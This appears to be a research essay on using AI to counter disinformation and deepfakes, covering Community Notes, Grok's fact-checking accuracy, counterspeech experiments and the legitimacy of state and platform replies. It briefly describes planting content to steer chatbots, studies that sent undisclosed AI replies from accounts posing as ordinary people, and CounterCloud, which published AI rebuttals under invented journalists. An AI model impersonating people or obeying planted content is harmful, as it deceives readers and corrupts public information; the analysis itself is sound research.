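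Newer browsing data show a similar problem. *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, used a language model to classify the articles participants opened about claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 and 2022 US elections. About 85% of the views went to articles that questioned the claims, so accurate information was easy to find. But only 42% of Trump supporters and 54% of Biden supporters opened any such article around the 2020 election. Just 4% and 9%, respectively, opened a dedicated fact-check, and 1% of participants accounted for 64% of all fact-check views.

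What people read next also matters. In the week after reading an article that questioned fraud claims, 34% of Trump supporters read one that did not, compared with 17% of Biden supporters. Lavigne and colleagues cite earlier research on climate change in which later reading sceptical opinion pieces cancelled out the effect of accurate reporting.

People's unwillingness to accept corrections explains less than their failure to see them. In January 2021, the same researchers showed a random half of a survey sample a shortened Associated Press fact-check of Trump's fraud claims. The fact-check modestly reduced belief in the false claims, by 0.18 standard deviations, and also helped people who approved of Trump tell true claims from false ones. Many people who believed the false claims would apparently have believed them a little less if they had seen a correction.

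These studies tracked the web pages people visited, not the text of social media posts, so they show how rarely people go to a correction. A note's main advantage over a fact-checking website is that it appears on the post itself, where people can see it without visiting another page. But most false posts have no note. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) describes a similar problem with professional fact-checks of election claims.

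### Who asks a chatbot

Guess and colleagues found that people rarely searched Google right after visiting an untrustworthy site. Asking a chatbot takes less effort, and many people now do it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.7 million English-language requests on X between February and September 2025 that asked Grok or Perplexity, another AI assistant, to check a post. According to Wack and Warren, a later version of the paper revised the total to about 1.6 million.

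People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. This is encouraging for counterspeech because a Republican who questions a Republican's post may be a follower inclined to believe it. But not every request reflects real doubt. Using a language model, Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of the queries in their own sample as rhetorical or as containing no question.

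Grok's replies on X usually have small audiences. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X let users tag Grok in public threads. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 77% of users asked Grok something only once. If a post gets 100,000 views and its Community Note appears at the usual point, about 41,000 of those views include the note. It would take more than 900 median Grok replies to get as many views. Replies under popular posts probably get more views than the median, but readers still have to open the thread to find them.

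Few of these requests seem to concern deepfakes. Wack and Warren found that 5% of the answered queries were about whether an image or video was authentic. That figure is probably too low, because they collected queries containing phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", and someone who suspects a deepfake may ask "is this AI?" instead.

Chatbots may also draw people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity on the programme after Grok's arrival with a projection from the three months before. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if Grok was responsible, people who asked it got quick answers while X lost some corrections that every later viewer would have seen. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests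 were neither more nor less likely to get a published note, but their comparison would miss volunteers who left the programme altogether.

### Whose corrections people accept

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI assistants' answers improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to answers they knew came from Grok, but not to Perplexity's answers. Grok's association with Elon Musk may explain the difference. If so, a platform's choice of assistant affects which voters its corrections persuade, even if the text is the same.

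Meta expected notes by users to seem less biased than expert fact-checks. In the study most relevant to that claim, *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some of them misleading. Some participants saw a simple flag on the misleading posts, attributed to experts or to other users, while others saw a note that explained the problem. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the simple flags.

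The notes gave reasons and the flags did not, so this does not show that people trust volunteers more than experts. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the explanations. *Trust the crowd*, which tested corrections of claims about homelessness, reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims as much as expert ones. Replacing experts with users therefore seems to have little effect on how well each correction works, so how many false posts get corrected, and how soon, matters more.

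AI authorship might matter more than the choice between experts and users. On X, raters of every political leaning preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes to human ones, though by the smallest margin on the right. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation.

Experiments on labelling content as AI-generated have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged short comments, some of which contained faulty arguments. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human-written, 2.88 for those labelled as AI-written, and 2.71 for unlabelled ones. The last two averages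 did not differ significantly, so the human label raised trust but the AI label does not seem to have lowered it.

Lower trust in the writer does not necessarily make a correction less persuasive. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, some of whom were told that AI had helped with the fact-check. The fact-check still improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This fits the finding that AI arguments lose most of their persuasive effect without facts, since readers can weigh a fact without trusting whoever supplied it. Disclosing AI's role should therefore do little to weaken a correction that links to an official polling date. It may weaken a correction more when the only evidence is a politician's denial of a private conversation, because readers then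 have to rely on trust.

### An experiment with AI replies on X

The evidence is least favorable for replies aimed at the person who wrote the post. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the field experiment that Rieger and Haim describe. In June and July 2024, the researchers searched X for hateful posts, checked them by hand and randomly assigned the people who wrote them to five groups. One group received no reply. The others received a reply that either appealed to empathy with the people attacked or warned that hateful posts could have consequences for the poster.

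Half of these replies were generic messages that people had written in advance. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote the other half, each in response to a particular post. The researchers sent all the replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary, politically neutral people, and did not disclose that AI had written some of them. They then tracked the 2,664 authors for two weeks.

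| Reply | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic appeal to empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI appeal to empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Toxicity here is a score from Google software that rates how abusive a text is. The score is compared with those of the author's posts in the two weeks before the reply.

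After adjusting for differences between users, Bär and colleagues found that the generic warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per person. The AI warning did not significantly reduce them, and users who received it wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the generic warning. The AI appeal to empathy made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their original post than if nobody had replied, and it led to more toxic posts than the generic appeal did.

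The word "backfire" is a little strong for these results. The main analysis included 18 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Four fell below it, ranging from 0.022 to 0.048, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. It is safer to conclude that the researchers found no good evidence that the AI replies helped.

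The experiment also can't show whether AI authorship or tailoring caused the difference, because every tailored reply came from AI and every generic one from people. Tailored replies by people might have done just as badly. Llama 3 is far weaker than models available in late 2026, but a better-written reply may still annoy someone who didn't ask for it.

Hate speech differs from disinformation because it expresses hostility, which evidence can't prove wrong. Someone who shared a fake news bulletin by mistake can check the facts and may welcome the correction, and notes on X do lead some authors to delete their posts. The maker of a deepfake already knows it is fake, so they learn nothing new from a warning or fact-check.

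### Can readers tell that AI wrote it?

Leaving out the disclosure might not hide AI authorship anyway. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2025) found that people and simple software could both easily tell AI-written replies to hateful posts from human ones. The two differed in politeness and specificity. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević asked three language models to counter conspiracy theories, a task closer to correcting disinformation. The replies were often generic and repetitive. Newer models probably write better replies, and if a reply sounds human, there is a question of whether readers should know who wrote it.

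The sender's identity matters most when a reply relies on social pressure. A warning that "people will think less of you" means little from a program, which cannot disapprove of anyone. Chung and colleagues report that counterspeech is more likely to change the behaviour of people who post hate when the sender belongs to their group and has many followers. A link to an election office's website doesn't depend on the sender in the same way.

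### Corrections outside English

Most of the experiments above used American or British participants, but many people who need corrections don't speak English. Bobek and colleagues found that slightly under half of requests to Grok were in English. Spanish was next at about 9%, and Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic each made up 5% to 7%. They note that Community Notes are skewed towards English, so a chatbot may be the only source of a correction for many users.

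An AI assistant works best when someone has already checked the claim in the relevant language. Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations. It published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April 2026, during the war in Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), an analysis of a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, describes cases in which Grok answered accurately and cited the group's work. If Factnameh closed, Grok would lose one of the few professional sources it can cite in Persian, and writing better replies would not make up for the lost investigations.

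*Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation* (Williams, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 creators on Chinese platforms, with audiences from about 1,500 followers to more than two million. The creators thought an AI that joined their comment sections by itself could handle large numbers of comments and mediate factual disputes. But they expected it to sound insincere and have little effect on hateful commenters, and they preferred tools that helped them write their own replies. Fifteen interviews cannot establish what Chinese users in general think, but they suggest that factual correction is one of the easier jobs to hand to AI.

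### Why bystanders may be enough

Defenders of counterspeech can answer that the field experiment on X measured the wrong people. Its results cover only people who posted hateful content, but a fake posted by one person may be seen by thousands of others. A correction succeeds if it informs those viewers, even if the person who posted the fake learns nothing and posts another. Studies described by Chung and colleagues support part of this argument. In some, a few counterspeakers influenced a discussion among moderates, and in others, counterspeech made bystanders feel more able to act.

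The evidence on belief also supports this argument. The survey experiments on fact-checks, AI answers and notes all found that ordinary readers learned something, including many whose politics inclined them to believe the claim. None of them required persuading the claim's author.

Counterspeech is weaker on reach. Suppose 100,000 people see a fake that would mislead one in five of them. A note appears after 59,000 have seen it and halves the share of later viewers who are misled, roughly as the warnings did in the deepfake experiments. About 15,900 people are misled instead of 20,000, so the note prevents about a fifth of the harm. Removal at the same moment would prevent about two fifths, although platforms often act later or not at all. Fewer people would see an AI reply further down the thread, so it would prevent less harm than the note, and its effect on those who did see it is unknown.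 Replies can also draw attention to the original. The Chinese creators worried that an AI that kept arguing would make hateful comments more visible.

Ignoring the author also has a drawback. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that people whose posts receive notes generally keep their followers. An account that posts fakes can therefore send the next one to the same audience, and each new fake needs its own correction, which will again reach only some of the people who see the fake. Suspending the account would interrupt this but would also remove the author's honest posts, and the author may return under another name.

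## How accurate AI fact-checkers are on fakes, and how they can be misled

AI fact-checkers do fairly well on claims that journalists or scientists have already examined. They do much worse on realistic fake footage just after an event, when a correction would be most useful. They also sometimes call real footage fake, and people who want them to give false answers can influence what they say.

### Why synthetic media is hard to check

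A person or program can check a suspicious video by finding the original, comparing it with independent reports, or inspecting the file itself.

Fact-checkers can expose a fake by finding the original if someone has altered or relabelled real material, but not if AI has generated the scene from nothing, because no original exists. In September 2026, for example, an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online, and the technology site Gizmodo compared it with the original Getty photograph (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real*, 2026).

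AI fact-checkers have few independent reports to draw on in the first hours after an event, and even accurate reports can mislead them. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly answered that the video appeared real, relying on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The reports were accurate, but they did not show that this video was genuine.

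Detection software looks for statistical traces that generators leave in images and sound. Platforms compress uploaded videos, which can erase those traces. If a forger changes only a face or a few words, software that scores the file as a whole may miss the change because most of the file is genuine. A new generator may also leave traces that the software's developers have never seen.

A chatbot may not run any such software. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, explains in ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) that Grok guesses what an image shows, partly from the words of the question. People who ask about the same image in different languages can therefore get different answers. He considers errors normal with blurry, cropped or fast-moving war footage.

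### Fakes that pass as real

The most detailed record of such errors concerns an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had more than 6.8 million views on X in June 2025. The person who posted it claimed it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute.

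DFRLab found that Grok was much more accurate after people had checked the video and posted the note. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, although some replies still called the footage real. A voter who asked before the note was up had almost a one in three chance of being told the fake was real. That is worse than no answer because it looks like independent confirmation, whereas a moderator who misses a fake leaves it up without vouching for it.

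Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, ran a more controlled test for NewsGuard in January 2026. They used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of false claims, then used a free tool to make a second version of each without the visible watermark. They showed both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

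| Chatbot | Missed the fake, watermark removed | Missed the fake, watermark visible | Answers admitting it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The first two columns count a refusal to answer as a miss, so they slightly overstate how often the chatbots accepted a fake as real. But many of the wrong answers were confident. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old as consistent with news reports. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated".

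Companies have released newer models since January, and chatbots' answers about the Trump–Xi photograph in September were more varied. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said it had too little evidence. One photograph cannot establish an error rate, but these answers show that whether a user gets a correction or a false confirmation can depend on which chatbot they ask. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports a similar problem in image search. The British fact-checking charity searched for screenshots of misleading videos it had already checked, and Google's AI summaries failed to recognise at least ten of the clips as inauthentic.

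### Real footage that AI calls fake

AI fact-checkers can also make the opposite error and discredit genuine material. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in 2025 an AI note writer on X disputed the date of a video of a "No Kings" protest against Donald Trump. The video was from 2025, and the program later acknowledged the mistake. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that during the 2026 war in Iran, Grok got the time and place of footage wrong and gave different answers in Persian and English.

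The Sora test included no genuine videos, so it measured how often chatbots missed fakes but not how often they called real videos fake. A chatbot that called every video fake would have scored perfectly. A useful test has to measure both errors, because most of the videos that people question may be real.

Suppose users question 1,000 videos, 100 of them synthetic, and a checker catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real videos. It flags 90 fakes and 90 real videos, so half of its "fake" verdicts are wrong. For 95% of those verdicts to be right, the checker could flag only about five of the 900 real videos, or about 0.5%.

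Platforms that remove fakes would misidentify just as many genuine videos if they relied on the same software. With these invented figures, automatic removal would take down 90 genuine videos, while automatic correction would leave them up but wrongly label them as fake. A false label is easier to reverse than a removal, but it could still persuade people that evidence of a real attack was fabricated.

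### Claims with settled sources

In a study cited by Laprevotte, medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines on X to be accurate. The study predates AI note writers, but it shows how accurate corrections can be when their writers have good sources. Someone correcting a false vaccine claim can link to clinical trials and health agencies, but there may be nothing to link to when correcting a new fake video. This fits the finding that AI notes have little or no advantage over human ones on posts about AI-generated content. The 98% figure covers only the accuracy of the notes and excludes false vaccine posts that had no note.

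Chatbots also do better on claims that someone has already checked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. The researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake in the question.

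On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. A successful answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results left them unchallenged more often than those results. A voter who asks a chatbot may therefore be better off than one who uses a search engine.

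These questions tested written claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, so the experiment is weak evidence of how chatbots would handle a video that appeared an hour ago. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), a separate audit in January, found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time. The audit used only ten claims, so its similarity to NPR's result may be partly chance.

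Comparisons with professional fact-checkers are harder to interpret because the professionals often disagree. In the latest version of the study by Renault and colleagues, which covered 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version, with 100 posts, found a wider gap (54.5% against 64.0%). Grok therefore comes close to an individual fact-checker on ordinary posts, but the professionals disagree too often for the comparison to show how often either is right. Grok and Perplexity also gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated.

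Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Community Notes at least include a link that readers can follow.

### What a wrong verdict does to readers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested what happens when an AI fact-checker makes mistakes. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, and others saw a fact-check written by people.

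ChatGPT 3.5 correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while the AI verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

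The fact-checks had two harmful effects that the average does not show. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took its doubt as a sign that the story might be true. These effects rest on only six headlines, but they show how a fact-checker that catches 90% of falsehoods can still fail to help people if it cannot also confirm what is true.

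This result is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT 3.5 often replied that it had no information about a story, while Grok and Perplexity can search the web. In the later experiment by Renault and colleagues, answers from such assistants made people's beliefs more accurate. But a more persuasive fact-checker does more damage each time it is wrong. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants, for example, gave less weight to a genuine confession after being falsely warned that it was fake.

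### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on camera may be able to mislead the public simply by claiming that the evidence is fake, even if AI fact-checkers make no mistake. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In a series of survey experiments, they showed Americans reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by an invented response from the politician. Some responses falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

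The false denial raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and it worked better than silence or an apology. It largely failed among people who had watched a video of the scandal. A bare denial is less believable to viewers because they have seen and heard what happened, rather than relying on a reporter's word.

These experiments predate the wide availability of realistic AI video, so video may protect the truth less well now. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning about deepfakes weakened the effect of a genuine confession, which also suggests this. People may already lean towards disbelief. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

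People have made such denials about real images in both recent wars involving Iran. In June 2025, some people attributed a picture of a body in the rubble to Syria, but it was genuine and came from Tehran, according to EDMO, the EU's network for monitoring disinformation. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, several posts claimed that footage from the school showed earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings in replies about the strike, according to ASL19. Counterspeech has a clear advantage over takedowns here because removing a false denial does not prove that the footage is real.

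According to its documentation, X plans to start displaying notes that confirm genuine posts, which would extend that advantage. An AI fact-checker would reduce the liar's dividend if it reliably confirmed real footage, but would increase it if it often called that footage fake.

### Raters who block accurate notes

X's scoring system helps stop like-minded users from publishing whatever they want, but it is worse at stopping a minority from blocking a note. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were hostile, meaning they marked down any note good enough to publish and rated the rest honestly.

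When about 12% of raters behaved this way every time, X's system published no helpful notes. X removes the ratings of people who often disagree with its final verdicts, but above 12%, the hostile raters shifted those verdicts and this filter no longer caught them. A coordinated group that targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to block them all, and notes with the other leaning were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to block 90% of the targeted notes.

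The simulations show only what could happen on X. Five percent of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes by June 2025 would be about 58,000 accounts, a large number to coordinate. But under X's scoring formula, blocking a single note takes far fewer people. Suppose a note's ratings average 0.6 after X's adjustments, and each hostile rating counts as −0.3. A note with 51 ratings, the median for human notes in Li and Bakker's study, would fall below the publication threshold after ten hostile ratings. A note with 22 ratings, the median for the study's AI notes, would fall below it after two. This calculation leaves out the second scoring model and the changes that X's hourly recalculation would make, but it shows why a shortage of raters also makes notes easier to block.

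Even with honest raters, the simulated system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. In the most polarised conditions, almost 80% of the notes it published did not meet the standard for helpfulness. Those notes were not necessarily false. The vaccine study suggests that published notes can be very accurate, so the greater danger is that good notes go unpublished.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes with one political leaning, since coordinated blocking in their simulations cut the publication rate of targeted notes from around 20% to about 1%. X would first need a reliable way to tell which side a note favours, and the scoring model estimates this poorly under attack. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note only if it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating, which protects it against one hostile rater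 but not ten. Laprevotte also cites research in which accounts manipulated the system by faking agreement across party lines.

### False pages written for chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what it finds. Networks of pro-Kremlin outlets publish large numbers of articles, and NPR reports that propagandists now use AI to write more of them. ASL19 warns that some people also plant instructions or content to steer chatbots towards particular sources.

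NPR's experiment suggests that state-controlled and state-aligned sites have had limited success so far in misleading AI tools. Most of the answers rejected the false stories, and they cited these sites about as often as search results linked to them. Anthropic's Claude cited them more often in the answers it got wrong than in those it got right. The bad sources may have caused the errors, or Claude may have failed on stories with few good sources. Wack, one of the researchers who studied questions to Grok, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A new fake during a crisis often creates those conditions.

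Fakes that copy a news outlet's format can also mislead chatbots. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine Le Point and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When asked about the claim, Meta AI attributed it to Le Point, which had never published it, and noted only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. The Connolly bulletin also imitated a news outlet, RTÉ, so a chatbot would have had to check whether RTÉ had broadcast it, not just whether RTÉ is a reliable source.

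### Better evidence, marks and honest doubt

The best-supported defence is to give the AI good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. The models did better when given selected evidence. Grok's use of the airport note and of Factnameh's work suggests that this also helps outside controlled tests. Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, and 147 times the next day. By 8 April they had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages.

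Fact-checkers can make their work easier to find by using ClaimReview, a standard format that lets software identify a claim and its verdict. They can also let AI companies' programs read their sites. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked those programs and 22.6% did not know whether they did.

An AI model that finds a fact-check can still give a wrong answer. Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims, and they gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles. Evidence can also become circular, because Grok cites Community Notes and X's own AI note writer uses Grok for research. Grok could repeat a wrong note to users, and a later AI note could draw on the same mistake.

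Hidden marks are more reliable, but only for files that carry them. Google's generators add an invisible mark called SynthID. In Chomnalez and Marchl's test, Gemini correctly identified all five images from Google's generator, even with the visible watermark removed. It could not do this for Sora's videos. Finding no mark therefore gives a chatbot almost no evidence about whether a file is real.

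An AI fact-checker can also reply that it does not know, as Copilot did with the Trump–Xi photograph. In June 2025, Grok did this consistently in more than 170 replies about a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, which was first posted as an April Fool's joke. This avoids a false verdict, but the experiment with ChatGPT 3.5 suggests that vague doubt can make a false story more believable. A more useful answer would explain what evidence is missing and who could provide it, for example that no broadcaster has confirmed the footage.

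## Who may speak back with AI, and on what terms

An accurate, persuasive correction can still come from someone who has no authority to send it or who hides their identity. According to Rieger and Haim, an institution can become legitimate through election or consent, like a parliament, through good results, like a central bank, or through a fair procedure, like a referendum. Evidence that AI counterspeech works concerns only results. Whether it is also legitimate depends on who is speaking, and a state, a platform and a private group each raise different problems.

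### When the state answers

American law puts few limits on a government answering a falsehood. The First Amendment stops the government from favouring some private opinions over others, but the government speech doctrine lets it choose its own message. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a Utah city keep a Ten Commandments monument in a park while refusing one from a small religious group, because the permanent monuments there were the city's own speech. California may therefore announce that a video of a candidate is fake without giving equal space to the video's maker.

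The government may not back its message with threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court held that officials may criticise a group forcefully but may not use state power to punish or suppress its views. Under that rule, a governor may say that a video is false but may not threaten the platform hosting it into removing it.

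The government speech doctrine does not always require the government to identify itself. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court treated a federal beef advertising campaign as government speech, although many of the advertisements credited only "America's Beef Producers". A spending rule partly fills this gap by barring federal agencies from paying for unauthorised propaganda. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the federal health department had broken the rule by sending television stations ready-made reports on Medicare in which a hired narrator signed off like a journalist. A federal agency that published AI-written rebuttals under invented bylines would probably break it too, but the rule does not bind the states.

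The political theorist Corey Brettschneider argued in 2012 that a democratic state should not ban hateful speech but has a duty to answer it. Howard explains in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* (2019) that this duty arises because a state that permits such speech and stays silent may seem to endorse it. Brettschneider limited the state to persuasion, not coercion, and allowed it to take sides only to defend free and equal citizenship. Correcting a false polling date falls within those limits because voting is part of equal citizenship, but defending a government's economic record does not.

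Howard doubts that the state is good at persuading people who reject liberal values. But Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) point out in *Counterspeech* that private citizens may lack the state's authority to reassure people whose equal standing a speaker has attacked. They add that fact-checkers are unlikely to change the minds of people who distrust them, and the same applies to governments.

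In September 2025, France's foreign ministry opened an X account called French Response to fight disinformation, and diplomats and fact-checkers run it, according to Politis' *France pushes back against online disinformation from US and Russia*. By February 2026 it had more than 180,000 followers, and the ministry put its reach at about 15 million impressions a week, according to Nilsson-Julien's (2026) *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X*. Impressions count how often a post appeared on a screen, so they do not show how many people changed their minds.

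One of the account's replies dealt with synthetic disinformation. A pro-Russian user had shared a video of doctored emails linking President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a website imitating the outlet France-Soir carried the same story. French Response sarcastically explained that AI had produced the images, that Russian networks were spreading the claim, and that the article did not exist, the last of which anyone could check.

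Other posts were closer to political argument. When the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, criticised European culture, the account posted a table comparing life expectancy, student debt and other measures in Europe and the United States (The Local's *The French diplomatic account trolling Russia and the US online* (2026)). Another post, which drew more than a million views, defended the EU's investigations of X against the charge of censorship. France is entitled to argue its case, but using the same account for political argument and fact-checking gives the government's critics a reason to dismiss its fact-checks. DE FACTO's *We must break the rules of prudence* calls the approach a new "strategy of influence", a phrase that could also describe much propaganda.

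Ruslan Trad of the Digital Forensic Research Lab told Nilsson-Julien that when a ministry copies the tone of trolls, audiences may see democratic institutions and disinformation networks as equivalent. The ministry's spokesman, Pascal Confavreux, replied, "We will respond to trolls, but we are not trolls ourselves."

French Response is in a weak position on X. The platform's owner, Elon Musk, had 241.5 million followers, more than 1,300 times as many as French Response had in February. In October 2026 France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders (Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026)). A state that relies on counterspeech therefore depends on a company that can set the rules and may be its opponent.

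AI would make it cheap for a state to reply to people individually, which is more troubling than replying from a public account. Journalists and opposition politicians can read a ministry's public post and object to it. If the ministry sent a tailored reply to each of 50,000 people who had shared a fake, few people would see more than one reply, so a biased or false one could easily escape notice. Someone who had only criticised the government might also get a reply from an official program and decide to post less. Public posts avoid this second problem, as does a chatbot that voters choose to consult.

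### One company in several roles

The same company runs X, the interface AI note writers use to submit notes, the largest of those writers, and Grok, the model that writer uses. The company was not elected, so its claim to legitimacy depends mainly on its procedures. Miller and colleagues, who work for the company, describe several checks. Human raters decide which notes appear and can see when AI wrote a note. The company's own Community Writer uses the public interface and must meet the same quotas as other AI writers. Anyone can inspect the ratings, the code that scores notes, and the Community Writer's code and prompts.

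These checks make it hard for X to publish a note that its raters reject, but they do not control which posts the Community Writer answers. Suppose that supporters of each of two parties publish 1,000 false posts, and the program submits notes on 400 from one side and 100 from the other. If raters approve a tenth of the notes in each group, one party receives 40 corrections and the other 10, even though every published note passed the same vote. This bias could arise unintentionally, because the program learns from past ratings which posts are likely to earn a note.

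Rival writers could fill such a gap, since the interface is open to them, but they don't compete on equal terms. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post in June 2026, the Community Writer submitted the first AI note 95% of the time. X also prohibits developers from training a frontier model on X's content, while one of the two models in the Community Writer is a version of Grok that the company trained on past notes.

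The company can also change the rules. In February 2025, after notes contradicted claims about the Ukrainian president's popularity, Musk wrote that governments and traditional media were increasingly "gaming" Community Notes and promised to fix it. Open code would let outsiders notice a change to the scoring formula, but not reverse it. The public data on which notes succeeded comes out 48 hours late, after most posts have stopped spreading.

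None of these checks covers Grok's direct answers to users, which appear without a vote. Obermaier and colleagues call for regular independent audits of AI used in counterspeech against hate speech. An audit of X would need to compare the false posts the Community Writer answered with those it skipped, and test Grok's answers separately.

### Programs that pretend to be people

Individuals and private groups such as campaigns and charities have a right to take part in public debate without being elected or following an approved procedure. They may use software to help them argue, but they can abuse that right by lying about who is speaking.

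An anonymous engineer demonstrated the danger in 2023 with a project called CounterCloud. The program collected articles from a list of news feeds, selected those worth answering, and had a language model write rebuttals, varying the tone and structure to make them harder to recognise. It published the rebuttals on a made-up news site under the names of invented journalists, with biographies and photographs. Some rebuttals also had fake reader comments or a clip of a synthetic newsreader. The program wrote replies to tweets in a similar way.

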